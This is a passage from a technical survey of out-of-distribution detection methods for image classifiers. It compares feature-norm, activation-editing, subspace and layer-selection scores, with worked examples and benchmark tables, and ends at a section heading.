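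The Euclidean lengths of the two vectors above are 7.1 and 5, so Euclidean length already partly accounts for inactive features. A weak result for ‖h‖₁ therefore does not necessarily mean an equally weak result for ‖h‖.

On the ResNet-50, NAN had a lower average FPR95 than energy (39.6%) and kNN (44.4%). On texture images, however, its FPR95 was 43.5%, against 39.3% for energy and 19.3% for kNN. Park and colleagues' explanation is that NAN is a form of classifier confidence, which can be high far from the training data. Dividing the kNN distance by NAN lowered the average FPR95 to 29.3%, so the two scores evidently make different mistakes.

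NAN should also fail if exact zeros are rare. In a ResNet-50, a pooled feature is zero, and so counts as inactive, only if its channel is zero at all 49 positions. Networks that replace the ReLU with a smoother function may almost never produce exact zeros.

### Feature Space Singularity

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that the features of OOD images gather around a single point, F*. They attribute this to how features move during training.

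Before training, the weights are random, and the features of all images, ID and OOD, lie close together near F*. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the loss on the training images, which also moves the features of every other image x:

rate of change of h(x) = −(sum over training images m of K(x, xₘ) gₘ)

Here gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of training image m. The matrix K(x, xₘ) compares how the features of x and xₘ respond to changes in the network's weights. If they respond in unrelated ways, K is close to zero, and training on xₘ hardly changes the features of x. The features of an image unlike all the training images therefore stay near F*, while those of ID images move away from it.

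The score is the distance from that point,

‖h − F*‖

with higher values meaning more familiar images. Huang and colleagues estimate F* by averaging the features of random noise images, so the score itself needs neither the training data nor the labels. If F* were exactly the origin, it would equal the feature norm. Short OOD features would then be a leftover from the start of training.

In a network trained on photographs of celebrities, non-face images were nearest to F*, followed by low-quality faces and then clear faces. The distance therefore measures image quality as well as whether an image shows a face, as the familiarity hypothesis would predict.

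For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, the distance score had an AUROC of 99.5%, compared with 99.1% for the Mahalanobis score and 89.9% for the MSP. For a ResNet-34 trained on 50 classes of dogs, with other ImageNet images as the OOD set, the AUROC was 93.1% for the distance score, 83.3% for the Mahalanobis score and 88.5% for the MSP. But the distance and Mahalanobis scores both combined all layers, changed the input slightly, and used 1,000 images from the OOD set for tuning, so the comparison with the MSP overstates how well the distance in the penultimate features would do by itself.

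Huang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs of bounded size. Some limit is necessary because Hein and colleagues proved that multiplying an input by a large enough factor can make the logits, and so the features, arbitrarily large. The distance from F* should also fail for an ordinary photograph that activates many channels, since it ignores the direction of the features from F*.

### OOD images with long features

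Müller and Hein compared feature lengths in a range of ImageNet models, with and without pre-training on a larger dataset. The natural photographs in NINCO often had longer features than ImageNet's test images, while noise and simple synthetic images tended to have shorter ones. They point out that the observations behind NAN came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

This is stronger evidence against length as a general OOD score than against the explanations for short features. A photograph of an unknown animal may contain fur, grass and eyes, and an ImageNet model has channels for all of these. Length is a reasonable cue for blank or noisy images but unreliable for detailed photographs of new classes. The 58.0% AUROC of ‖h‖₁ on ImageNet, measured on plants, scenes and textures, is consistent with this.

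### Editing the features: ReAct, ASH and SCALE

Another group of methods changes h, passes the changed vector through the unchanged head, and computes energy from the new logits. ReAct, short for rectified activations, limits every feature to a maximum value c:

hᵢ′ = min(hᵢ, c)

The usual choice for c is a high percentile of the feature values of ID images. Sun (2023) writes in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* that the purpose is to remove abnormally high activations that make a network overconfident. Sun connects these activations with batch normalisation, which rescales OOD inputs using ID statistics that do not fit them.

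ASH, short for activation shaping, works on the small features instead. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, analyse the version called ASH-S. It sets all but the largest features of an image to zero and multiplies the rest by eʳ, where

r = (sum of all features) / (sum of the largest features)

Their own method, SCALE, computes the same r but keeps every feature and multiplies the whole vector by eʳ. In their ImageNet experiments, "the largest features" are the top 15%, or about 307 of 2,048.

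To see how differently these edits work, consider an invented network with four features, two classes and no biases. The first logit is the sum of the first two features, and the second logit is the sum of the last two. An ID image has features h = (2.5, 2.2, 0.1, 0.2), and an OOD image has h = (0.2, 6, 0.3, 0.5).

The OOD image has logits 6.2 and 0.8, so its energy is log(e^6.2 + e^0.8) = 6.20. ReAct with c = 2 changes its feature vector to (0.2, 2, 0.3, 0.5). The logits become 2.2 and 0.8, and the energy drops to log(e^2.2 + e^0.8) = 2.42. The same steps lower the ID image's energy only from 4.71 to 4.02.

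For ASH and SCALE, we use the largest quarter of the features, here a single feature, to define r. This gives r = 5/2.5 = 2 for the ID image and r = 7/6 ≈ 1.17 for the OOD image.

| Method | Energy, ID image | Energy, OOD image | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.71 | 6.20 | No |
| ReAct | 4.02 | 2.42 | Yes |
| Pruning only | 2.58 | 6.00 | No |
| ASH | 18.5 | 19.3 | No |
| SCALE | 34.7 | 19.9 | Yes |

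The head sums the features' contributions to each logit, so one extreme feature can produce as high a logit as several moderate ones, and softmax receives only the total. Here the OOD total came almost entirely from one feature. ReAct uses this by limiting that feature, and SCALE by favouring vectors with more evenly spread activity. ASH prunes the ID image's second strong feature, and in this example its rescaling does not fully make up for the loss.

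Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. As they pruned more features without rescaling, the AUROC steadily fell. Rescaling alone raised it until the largest 15% defined r, after which it declined. The full comparison used the older torchvision weights:

| Score | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
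| MSP | 65.7% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 85.2% | 76.2% |
| Energy | 68.6% | 75.9% | 38.4% | 89.5% | 76.2% |
| ReAct | 66.8% | 77.4% | 26.3% | 93.7% | 75.6% |
| ASH | 62.0% | 79.6% | 16.9% | 96.5% | 75.5% |
| SCALE | 59.8% | 81.4% | 16.5% | 96.5% | 76.2% |

The gains over energy are large on far-OOD images and much smaller on near-OOD images, where SCALE still accepted about 60% of the images. SCALE's advantage over ASH is mostly on near-OOD images. SCALE also leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged, because multiplying all features by one number preserves the order of the logits, apart from the influence of the biases. With ReAct or ASH, a user can keep the original accuracy by running the head twice, once on h for classification and once on the edited vector for the detection score.

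To explain why r tends to be higher for ID images, Xu and colleagues model the features as Gaussian values with the negative ones set to zero. They prove that r is higher for ID images over a range of percentiles if the Gaussian's ratio of mean to standard deviation is larger for ID images than for OOD images. They tested whether the features fit a Gaussian and got average p-values above 0.05, which means only that the test found no clear deviation. The separation in r is better established, because they measured it directly for ImageNet and a set of plant photographs.

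This can be true even though Park and colleagues found that ID images have more inactive features. An ID image could have more completely inactive features and still spread its activity more evenly over the others.

All three methods rely on activity being distributed differently in ID and OOD features, so they should fail when the distributions are the same, or when ID images also depend on a few extreme features. On CIFAR-10, ReAct barely changed the average FPR95 of a DenseNet, which was 26.5% compared with 26.6% for energy. Müller and Hein found little benefit from ASH for ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. The FPR95 of ASH was 79.0% for a ResNet-18, compared with 79.9% for the maximum logit, and 78.3% for a ResNet-34, compared with 75.3%. ReAct also fails badly on some newer ResNet-50 weights.

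### Subspace scores: ViM and NECO

ViM (virtual-logit matching) adds a term for how far h has moved in directions where training features hardly vary, which ReAct, ASH and SCALE do not check. These directions may include the null space of W, but ViM finds them from the features, not from W alone.

Wang and colleagues first shift the origin of feature space to absorb the biases. They then use principal component analysis to find the main subspace, which contains the directions with the most variation in the training features. The part of h outside it is the residual, h_R. ViM turns the length of the residual into a logit for an imaginary extra class:

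v = α‖h_R‖

α = (average maximum logit) / (average residual length), both over training images

The scaling makes v comparable in size to the real logits. ViM then applies softmax to all C + 1 logits, and the probability of the extra class measures how unfamiliar the image is. Writing E for the energy of the real logits, this probability is

p = eᵛ / (eᵛ + eᴱ), so log(p / (1 − p)) = v − E

Thresholding p is therefore the same as thresholding E − α‖h_R‖, which is the energy minus a penalty for the residual.

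In the three-feature example from the theory section, the vectors (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 6) have the same logits and the same energy, 4.05. If the third feature is the residual direction and α = 0.5, their penalties are 0 and 3. The extra class then gets a probability of 0.02 for the first vector and 0.26 for the second, so ViM can rank them correctly, unlike softmax on the real logits.

On the contrastively trained ResNet-50 of Park and colleagues, ViM's advantage over energy came entirely from one OOD set. The table gives FPR95.

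| Score | Plants (iNaturalist) | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 21.0% | 47.1% | 51.2% | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| ViM | 27.8% | 48.1% | 57.8% | 14.5% | 37.0% |

Textures look very different from the objects in ImageNet, so their features plausibly leave the main subspace. The features of plant and scene photographs may stay largely within it, where the residual adds mostly noise. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ViM lowered the average FPR95 to 37.6%, from 47.2% with energy. But for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Müller and Hein measured 79.6% with ViM, almost the same as with the maximum logit.

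ViM should also perform poorly if new ID images have large residuals. Its α depends on the residuals of training images, which neural collapse can make much smaller than those of test images.

NECO uses the share of the feature vector's length that lies inside the main subspace:

NECO = ‖h_P‖ / ‖h‖

where h_P is the part of h inside the subspace. The share is 1 for (4, 1, 0) and 0.57 for (4, 1, 6). If neural collapse makes OOD features nearly orthogonal to ID features, the share should be close to 1 for ID images and close to 0 for OOD images.

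NECO divides by ‖h‖, so it ignores length. The short vector (0.4, 0.1, 0) also has a share of 1, although it is a tenth as long as (4, 1, 0). To correct this, the method can multiply the share by the maximum logit, which gives 4 for the longer vector and 0.4 for the shorter one. Neither version helps detect an OOD image whose features are long and lie inside the main subspace.

### NNGuide, fDBD and NCI

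NNGuide multiplies an image's energy by a measure of its similarity to the training data. It finds the k training images whose features point in the most similar directions and computes

score = E(x) × average over the neighbours of (E(xᵢ) × cosine between h and hᵢ)

Suppose all neighbours have an energy of 10. NNGuide gives an OOD image with an energy of 8 and cosines of 0.5 a score of 8 × 10 × 0.5 = 40, and an ID image with an energy of 7 and cosines of 0.9 a score of 7 × 10 × 0.9 = 63. Energy alone would have ranked the OOD image higher. NNGuide has to store training features, as kNN does, because it compares each input with training images, which softmax does not. It is likely to fail when an OOD image has both high energy and close neighbours, as a wolf might if the training images were of dogs.

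fDBD, the fast decision boundary based detector, measures how far h is from the points where the predicted class would change. If c is the predicted class, the distance to the boundary with class j is

(z_c − z_j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖

where w_c and w_j are rows of W. fDBD averages this distance over all other classes and divides it by ‖h − μ‖, the distance from h to the mean μ of the training features. In the three-feature example, suppose μ = (2.5, 2.5, 0). Then (4, 1, 0) is 2.12 from the boundary and 2.12 from μ, so it scores 1.00. The vector (4, 1, 6) is equally far from the boundary but 6.36 from μ, and scores 0.33. The division also lowers the score of (8, 2, 0), which softmax treats as the most certain of the three, to 0.77. The score does not need stored training images. It should fail for OOD images whose features lie deep inside the region of one class, at a normal distance from μ.

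NCI (Neural Collapse Inspired) checks whether the centred feature vector points in the direction of the predicted class's weights, and adds a term for length:

score = w_c · (h − μ) / ‖h − μ‖ + α‖h‖₁

Under neural collapse, the centred features of ID images line up with these weights. The direction term is 0.71 for the familiar vector (4, 1, 0) and 0.24 for the unfamiliar vector (4, 1, 6), which is the right order. Adding the length term with α = 0.1 raises the scores to 1.21 and 1.34, which reverses the order because the unfamiliar vector is longer. NCI therefore depends on OOD features being short or on α being small enough. The direction term can also fail if the features have not collapsed enough to line up with the weights.

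Müller and Hein tested four of these scores on two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one contrastively (78.7% accuracy) and one as an ordinary classifier (80.9%). The table gives FPR95.

| Score | Contrastive, far | Contrastive, near | Ordinary, far | Ordinary, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.0% | 70.5% | 66.2% | 80.7% |
| Maximum logit | 35.5% | 67.7% | 71.3% | 82.5% |
| ViM | 61.7% | 87.4% | 32.4% | 84.1% |
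| NECO | 34.4% | 67.8% | 72.0% | 83.4% |
| NNGuide | 23.5% | 69.4% | 52.2% | 81.9% |
| fDBD | 30.7% | 74.1% | 65.7% | 88.5% |

On near-OOD images, none of the four scores beat the better of the MSP and the maximum logit on either network. On far-OOD images, NNGuide beat both the MSP and the maximum logit by at least 12 points, while NECO stayed within about a point of the maximum logit. ViM was by far the best on the ordinary network and the worst on the contrastive one.

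ViM's poor result on the contrastive network is hard to reconcile with the experiment of Park and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50 with the same type of training and the same accuracy. Müller and Hein report an average far-OOD error rate of 61.7% over iNaturalist, textures and a third set. The average could not exceed 47% with the error rates that Park and colleagues measured on iNaturalist and textures, even if ViM accepted every image in the third set. The two experiments must therefore differ in something besides the third set, such as the exact weights, the image preprocessing or the implementation of the score.

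## Experiments that probe the features and compare layers

A detection result can be weak because the penultimate features lack the information that distinguishes OOD images from ID images, or because the features contain this information but the score doesn't capture it. Ordinary detection experiments can't show which is the cause, because they test the features and the score together.

A detector can fail because the features lack the information needed to recognise OOD images, or because its score doesn't use that information well. To find out which, researchers train a second classifier on the features, using labelled examples of OOD images. If this supervised probe also fails, a better score is unlikely to help. An earlier layer may still have the missing information, so other experiments compare detection at different depths of the network.

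### Garrepalli's oracle detectors

Garrepalli trained ResNet-34s on some of the classes in a dataset and treated the rest as novel. The networks learned six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes or 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the network on 60% of the images from the known classes.
2. Take another 20% of those images and an equal number from the novel classes, and compute their penultimate features. Train a random forest of 1,000 decision trees to tell known from novel using only these features. Garrepalli calls this classifier an oracle.
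3. Test the oracle on the remaining 20% of the known images and an equal number of fresh images from the novel classes.

A second version of the oracle learns each known class separately and puts all novel images in one extra class. Garrepalli also trained networks on every class, including the novel ones, and fitted oracles to their features. Comparing these networks with those trained only on the known classes shows how much information is lost by leaving the novel classes out of training.

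The table gives AUROCs for networks with ordinary softmax training, using the better oracle for each dataset.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| Isolation forest | 59.3% | 51.0% |
| MSP | 73.4% | 67.5% |
| Maximum logit | 77.6% | 71.7% |
| Oracle | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Oracle, network trained on all classes | 98.7% | 82.2% |

The oracle beat the best practical score by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.6 points on CIFAR-100. Garrepalli's headline gaps of 19.6 and 10.4 points are larger because they come from networks that also learned to reconstruct their input images.

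So the features contained a lot of information that the maximum logit did not capture. Yet the two detectors that used the features directly did worst, and the local outlier factor did worse than guessing. Garrepalli did not test the Mahalanobis or kNN scores, which might have done better.

On CIFAR-100, adding the novel classes to the training set raised the oracle's AUROC by only two points, to 82.2%, which also suggests that training on known classes alone is not the main problem. Most of the remaining shortfall probably comes from the weakness of the networks, which classified only about 56% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly.

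### Linear probes on ImageNet features

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Its probe is a linear classifier trained to separate ID features from the features of one OOD set, then tested on held-out images. The paper calls the probe's shortfall from an AUROC of 100% an irreducible error, meaning that no score computed from those features could remove it.

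The probe could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets from in-distribution images. One of these sets was ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from classes in the larger ImageNet collection that don't overlap with the 1,000 training classes. The error fell only slowly as models got larger, and even a very large transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data had an error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

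Features can lose a distinction that is obvious to a person. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as the OOD images. The network was 95% accurate on its own classes, but the features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats when plotted along their two main directions. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. This would be expected if training keeps only the information that separates the known classes.

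Missing information was only part of the problem on ImageNet. Li and colleagues also computed the Mahalanobis score from only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions of the combined ID and OOD features. With the best number of directions for each OOD set, the AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. For the transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the probe. The full set of features evidently contained the useful evidence along with a lot of irrelevant variation.

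This selection needs OOD images, so it can't serve as a practical detector. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are meant to do something similar with ID data alone. On ImageNet-OOD, they improved detection for the ResNets but made little difference for the transformers or made detection worse. The selection using OOD images did better in every case.

The useful directions also varied between OOD sets. For one transformer, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD images improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of textures and of the plants and animals in iNaturalist. Tuning a detector on one kind of OOD image may therefore make it worse at detecting others.

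### Distance as a measure of novelty

Li and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from these failures. A distance score measures how unusual an image's features are compared with those of the training data. Whether the image comes from a different distribution is another question, because the answer also depends on how common such features are among OOD images. As in the optimality theorem for kNN, the best ranking needs both densities, in the ratio

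p(h | OOD) / p(h | ID)

and a distance or density score estimates only the denominator.

They illustrate this with one feature that follows a Gaussian with variance 1, whose mean is 0 for ID data and 2 for OOD data. Scoring by the true ID density treats −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar, although −2 is much more likely to be ID. The AUROC of this score works out to 85.5%. A Gaussian model centred far to the left of all the data would describe the ID data very poorly, but it ranks values from low to high, which gives an AUROC of 92.1%, the highest possible here.

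Real features can behave similarly. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix Σ with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the Euclidean one. As they did, the Gaussian model fitted the ID features worse and worse, yet detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Euclidean distance also beat the Mahalanobis score on the near-OOD set in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Maciejewski and colleagues.

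The objection is correct about guarantees. No score can be best for every OOD set without some assumption about the OOD data, and the kNN theorem relies on an assumption about where OOD features fall. The objection is less convincing as a reason to give up on distances, which will detect OOD images if most of them do land far from the training features. Li and colleagues accept that such methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. In my reading, the more useful lesson from their results is that a better model of the ID features need not be a better detector.

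### Why a probe can overstate what is usable

A supervised probe can separate OOD from ID inputs better than a detector built only from ID data, even when both use the same features, because the probe learns from OOD examples which features are useful. Suppose a network has 512 uncorrelated features with variance 1, and OOD images differ from ID images only by a shift of 3 in one of them. A probe that has learned to use that feature has an AUROC of about 98%. The Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of only about 58%, because ordinary variation in the other 511 features largely hides the shift.

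Garrepalli's oracle had a further advantage because its training and test images came from the same novel classes. If those classes were horses and ships, the oracle could learn to recognise them without necessarily getting better at detecting frogs. Li and colleagues found this kind of failure when they trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but often did not assign hamsters and mice to it.

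A probe may also learn to tell datasets apart by their compression, resolution or framing, without detecting anything new in the content. Garrepalli's design largely rules this out by taking the known and novel classes from one dataset, but the probes for textures and iNaturalist lack this control.

Probes can also underestimate how well the features separate ID from OOD inputs. If ID features lie near 0 and OOD features lie near −5 and 5, a linear probe can do no better than chance, while the distance from 0 separates them perfectly. The error that Li and colleagues call irreducible is therefore irreducible only for linear scores. However, none of the six detectors they compared beat the probe on ImageNet-OOD for any of twelve models. The choice of probe can matter a lot. On the CIFAR-10 networks that were also trained to reconstruct images, Garrepalli's two oracles had AUROCs of 98.3% and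 85.1% from the same features.

### Early layers in the 2018 and 2019 experiments

Lee and colleagues compared layers by computing a separate Mahalanobis score after each block of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Scores from earlier blocks were often better than the score from the final features at detecting Tiny ImageNet images, LSUN scene photographs and adversarial images. They report similar trends for ResNets, so they combined the scores from all layers using learned weights, which could fall close to zero for layers that didn't help.

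In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) used a single layer instead. They argued that the last layers specialise in separating the known classes, while earlier layers describe the training data as a whole. Their method trains a one-class SVM at each layer, using only the channel averages of ID images. It then keeps the layer whose SVM best separates ID images from one OOD set.

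For a ResNet-44, the method selected the thirteenth residual layer with CIFAR-10 and the ninth with CIFAR-100. "Early" is relative here, because a ResNet-44 has 21 residual blocks, so if each residual layer is one block, the thirteenth is slightly past the middle.

The table gives FPR95 for the network trained on CIFAR-10. The results for ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, which Abdelzad and colleagues computed at the end of the network, use small changes to the input, but the SVM results do not.

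| OOD set | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | SVM on layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 36.2% | 19.9% | 68.4% | 7.9% |
| LSUN | 27.8% | 8.7% | 63.5% | 2.5% |
| iSUN | 30.0% | 10.0% | 66.2% | 7.4% |
| SVHN | 21.2% | 9.8% | 16.9% | 4.4% |

These are large gains, but Abdelzad and colleagues chose the layer using Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the test sets. They defend the choice by showing that they would have chosen the same layer with any of the four OOD sets in the table. This reasonably answers the concern about tuning on the test data, but it does not show that the layer would suit OOD images prepared in the same way as CIFAR-10, because none of the four sets was. Abdelzad and colleagues did not test the CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100.

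### The OpenOOD results

ReAct, which limits large activations, worked best on the last block in its developers' experiments. This suggests only indirectly that the OOD signal lies near the end of the network, because an edit to an earlier block also changes the input to every later block.

Zhang and colleagues compared these approaches more directly in the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, using ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis score had an average near-OOD AUROC of 84.2% when it used only the penultimate features, but 60.4% when it combined all layers. A method based on Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of channels respond together at each layer, scored 58.7%.

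Differences in tuning may account for some of the conflict with the 2018 results. Zhang and colleagues set aside OOD images for choosing a detector's settings. For the CIFAR benchmarks, these are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that do not appear in the test data. On SVHN, the all-layer score had an AUROC of 77.4% in OpenOOD, compared with 99.1% when Lee and colleagues learned the weights from SVHN images and changed the inputs. The networks also differed, so the 22-point gap cannot be attributed to tuning alone.

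### The best hidden layer, chosen with hindsight

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the energy formula to every layer. Where energy normally uses the logits, they used the layer's activations aᵢ:

layer energy = log Σᵢ exp(aᵢ)

They then reported the result for the best hidden layer, which they identified using the OOD labels. They also chose the direction of the score after seeing the results, because OOD images had higher values than ID images in some layers. Choosing the direction this way means that no layer can have an AUROC below 50%. The figures therefore show what a hidden layer could achieve if one knew which layer to use, much like the results of a supervised probe.

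The table gives AUROCs for ordinary energy and for the best hidden layer. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Network and training set | Near, energy | Near, best hidden layer | Far, energy | Far, best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 90.3% | 91.2% | 96.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.9% | 71.6% | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-200 | 82.5% | 86.7% | 90.9% | 76.1% |
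| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 79.0% | 89.5% | 89.8% |

Even when chosen using OOD labels, the best hidden layer scored nine points below the logits on CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets and almost 15 points below them on ImageNet-200's far-OOD sets. Some detectors at the end of the network also outperform energy. In the experiments of Rajasekaran and colleagues, kNN on the penultimate features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 scored 90.6% on near-OOD sets, about the same as the best hidden layer, without using OOD labels to choose a layer.

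Guglielmo and Masana also tried to avoid choosing a layer by collecting the energies of all layers into one short vector per image. They scored this vector by its Mahalanobis distance, by its distance to its nearest neighbours, or by how badly a small autoencoder reconstructed it. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score did best, with 85.1% on near-OOD sets and 89.0% on far-OOD sets. Ordinary energy did better on both, and Guglielmo and Masana conclude that the problem of choosing the layer remains unsolved.

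### Choosing layers without OOD data

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose layers using only ID images. It covers several kinds of pre-trained model, and CLIP in the most detail. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and it can classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The detection score is the softmax probability of the best-matching text.

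The first experiment tested each layer separately by passing its features through the model's own final projection or classifier head. Most models did best at the last layer, and the exceptions were few and small. This test puts early layers at a disadvantage because the final head was trained only on the last layer's features.

Their method averages the scores from several layers and always includes the last one. To choose the others, it takes these steps:

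1. Compute the averaged score on unlabelled ID images for many combinations of up to five layers.
2. Sort the scores for each combination into a histogram, where p_b is the share of images in bin b.
3. Compute the entropy of the histogram, −Σ p_b log p_b, and choose the combination with the lowest value.

When entropy is low, ID images get similar scores, so an OOD image with a different score should be easier to notice. This is a rule of thumb, because a score that gave every image the same value would have the lowest entropy but be useless. For CLIP, however, Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that combinations with lower entropy also tended to have a lower FPR95.

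With ImageNet as the ID data, the average FPR95 over four OOD sets changed as follows:

| CLIP model | Last layer | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet (RN50x4) | 45.2% | 41.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 42.3% | 30.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 37.2% | 37.1% |

The gains were large for two transformers, modest for the ResNet and negligible for the largest transformer. They also varied across OOD sets. For ViT-B/16, FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on the SUN scene photographs. On two near-OOD sets, the method raised the average AUROC from 68.1% to 75.7%.

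Combining layers changed little for transformers trained as ordinary classifiers. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute this to how predictions develop through the network. In these supervised transformers, the early layers produced almost uniform class probabilities and added little useful evidence. CLIP's layers contain different information but often agree on the class, so averaging them can cancel errors. An ordinary ResNet classifier is trained similarly to the supervised transformers, so the CLIP results are weak evidence that combining layers would help a ResNet.

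The best layers also depended on the ID data. Only four combinations were among the 50 best for both ImageNet and Pascal VOC, another set of photographs.

### Resizing and other low-level differences

The results may conflict because early layers respond more to how an image was processed than to its content. Shrinking a photograph to 32×32 pixels can leave jagged edges if the software skips pixels without first smoothing the image. CIFAR images were processed differently and may lack this pattern. Early channels respond to edges and fine textures, so they could separate the two datasets even if both showed the same kinds of object.

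Guglielmo and Masana give good evidence that hidden layers can detect such differences. They altered CIFAR-10 test images without changing what the images showed, and treated the altered images as OOD. The best hidden layer raised the AUROC from 84.4% to 99.7% for one kind of noise, from 80.0% to 94.2% for pixelation, and from 56.5% to 83.0% for changes in brightness. It did better than the logits on all 19 types of alteration.

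The results for individual OOD sets partly fit the same explanation. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the all-layer figures come from OpenOOD.

| OOD set | Energy | Mahalanobis, all layers | Best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 61.3% | 88.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.8% | 59.6% | 92.3% |
| Places365 | 89.3% | 66.6% | 92.1% |
| Textures | 89.5% | 52.5% | 93.5% |
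| SVHN | 91.8% | 77.4% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 94.3% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

The all-layer score was almost perfect on MNIST, whose white digits on black backgrounds look nothing like photographs, and much worse on everything else. The best hidden layer's advantage over energy was smallest on CIFAR-100, which was prepared most like CIFAR-10, and largest on the two digit sets. Zhang and colleagues note that the far-OOD sets differ from CIFAR-10 in low-level statistics as well as content.

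Two results fit less well. The all-layer score was close to chance on textures, even though textures also differ from CIFAR-10 in their low-level statistics. And on ImageNet-200, the best hidden layer improved detection of near-OOD images but worsened it for far-OOD images, the opposite of what one would expect. This second result is weaker counterevidence than it seems. Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet OOD sets into near and far by how hard they were to detect, so the near-OOD sets may not be the most similar to ImageNet in their low-level statistics.

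The conflict is clearest on Tiny ImageNet. Abdelzad and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.3% from a single earlier layer, while the all-layer score in OpenOOD reached 59.6%. Different resizing could explain much of this gap, but the two experiments also used different networks, scores and ways of choosing settings. None of these studies tested resizing by itself. One could test it by resizing the ID and OOD images through the same steps and checking whether the earlier layer still does better.

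Sensitivity to image quality can be useful or harmful, depending on what the detector is for. An early layer could be the better choice for detecting a faulty camera or a change in image processing. The same sensitivity causes false alarms if a blurry photograph of a dog counts as in-distribution, as it does for Zhang and colleagues. For detecting new kinds of object in similar photographs, the evidence from ResNets mostly favours the penultimate features over earlier layers.

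## Experiments that change how the network is trained

The experiments so far mostly compared trained networks, which tend to differ in several ways. ViM, for example, was the best score for far-OOD images on one ResNet-50 and the worst on another, but the two networks also differed in loss, training recipe and accuracy. A retraining experiment changes one part of the training, keeps the rest fixed and repeats the run from several random starts. If detection performance changes by more than it varies between starts, the altered part caused the change. It's harder to tell which property of the features was responsible, because a new loss or constraint usually alters the features, the logits and the accuracy together.

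### Feature collapse and the residual connection

Many of these experiments try to prevent feature collapse, in which a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute it to classifiers discarding input information that they don't need for the training data. Feature collapse differs from neural collapse, in which the features of training images gather at their class means, while those of OOD images may lie elsewhere.

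Residual connections make feature collapse harder. Suppose a block computes f(x) = x + g(x), and g changes distances by at most a factor c, with c below 1. For two inputs x and y,

f(x) − f(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y))

The second bracket has a length of at most c‖x − y‖. At one extreme it points directly against the first bracket, and at the other it points the same way, so

(1 − c)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − y‖

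A mapping with positive lower and upper limits is bi-Lipschitz. The lower limit comes from the shortcut. Without the shortcut, the layer would compute only g and could send every input to the same point while still satisfying the condition on c.

The limits multiply from block to block. Eight blocks with c = 0.5 keep every distance between 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004 and 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 times its original value, so two images at a distance of 10 end up between 0.04 and 256 apart. This rules out exact collapse, but an OOD image could still be closer to the training features than many ID images.

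The guarantee also concerns distances between pixel values, which poorly measure how similar two images are in content. A photograph of a dog may be farther from a shifted copy of itself than from a photograph of a different animal in the same pose.

### Why downsampling breaks the guarantee

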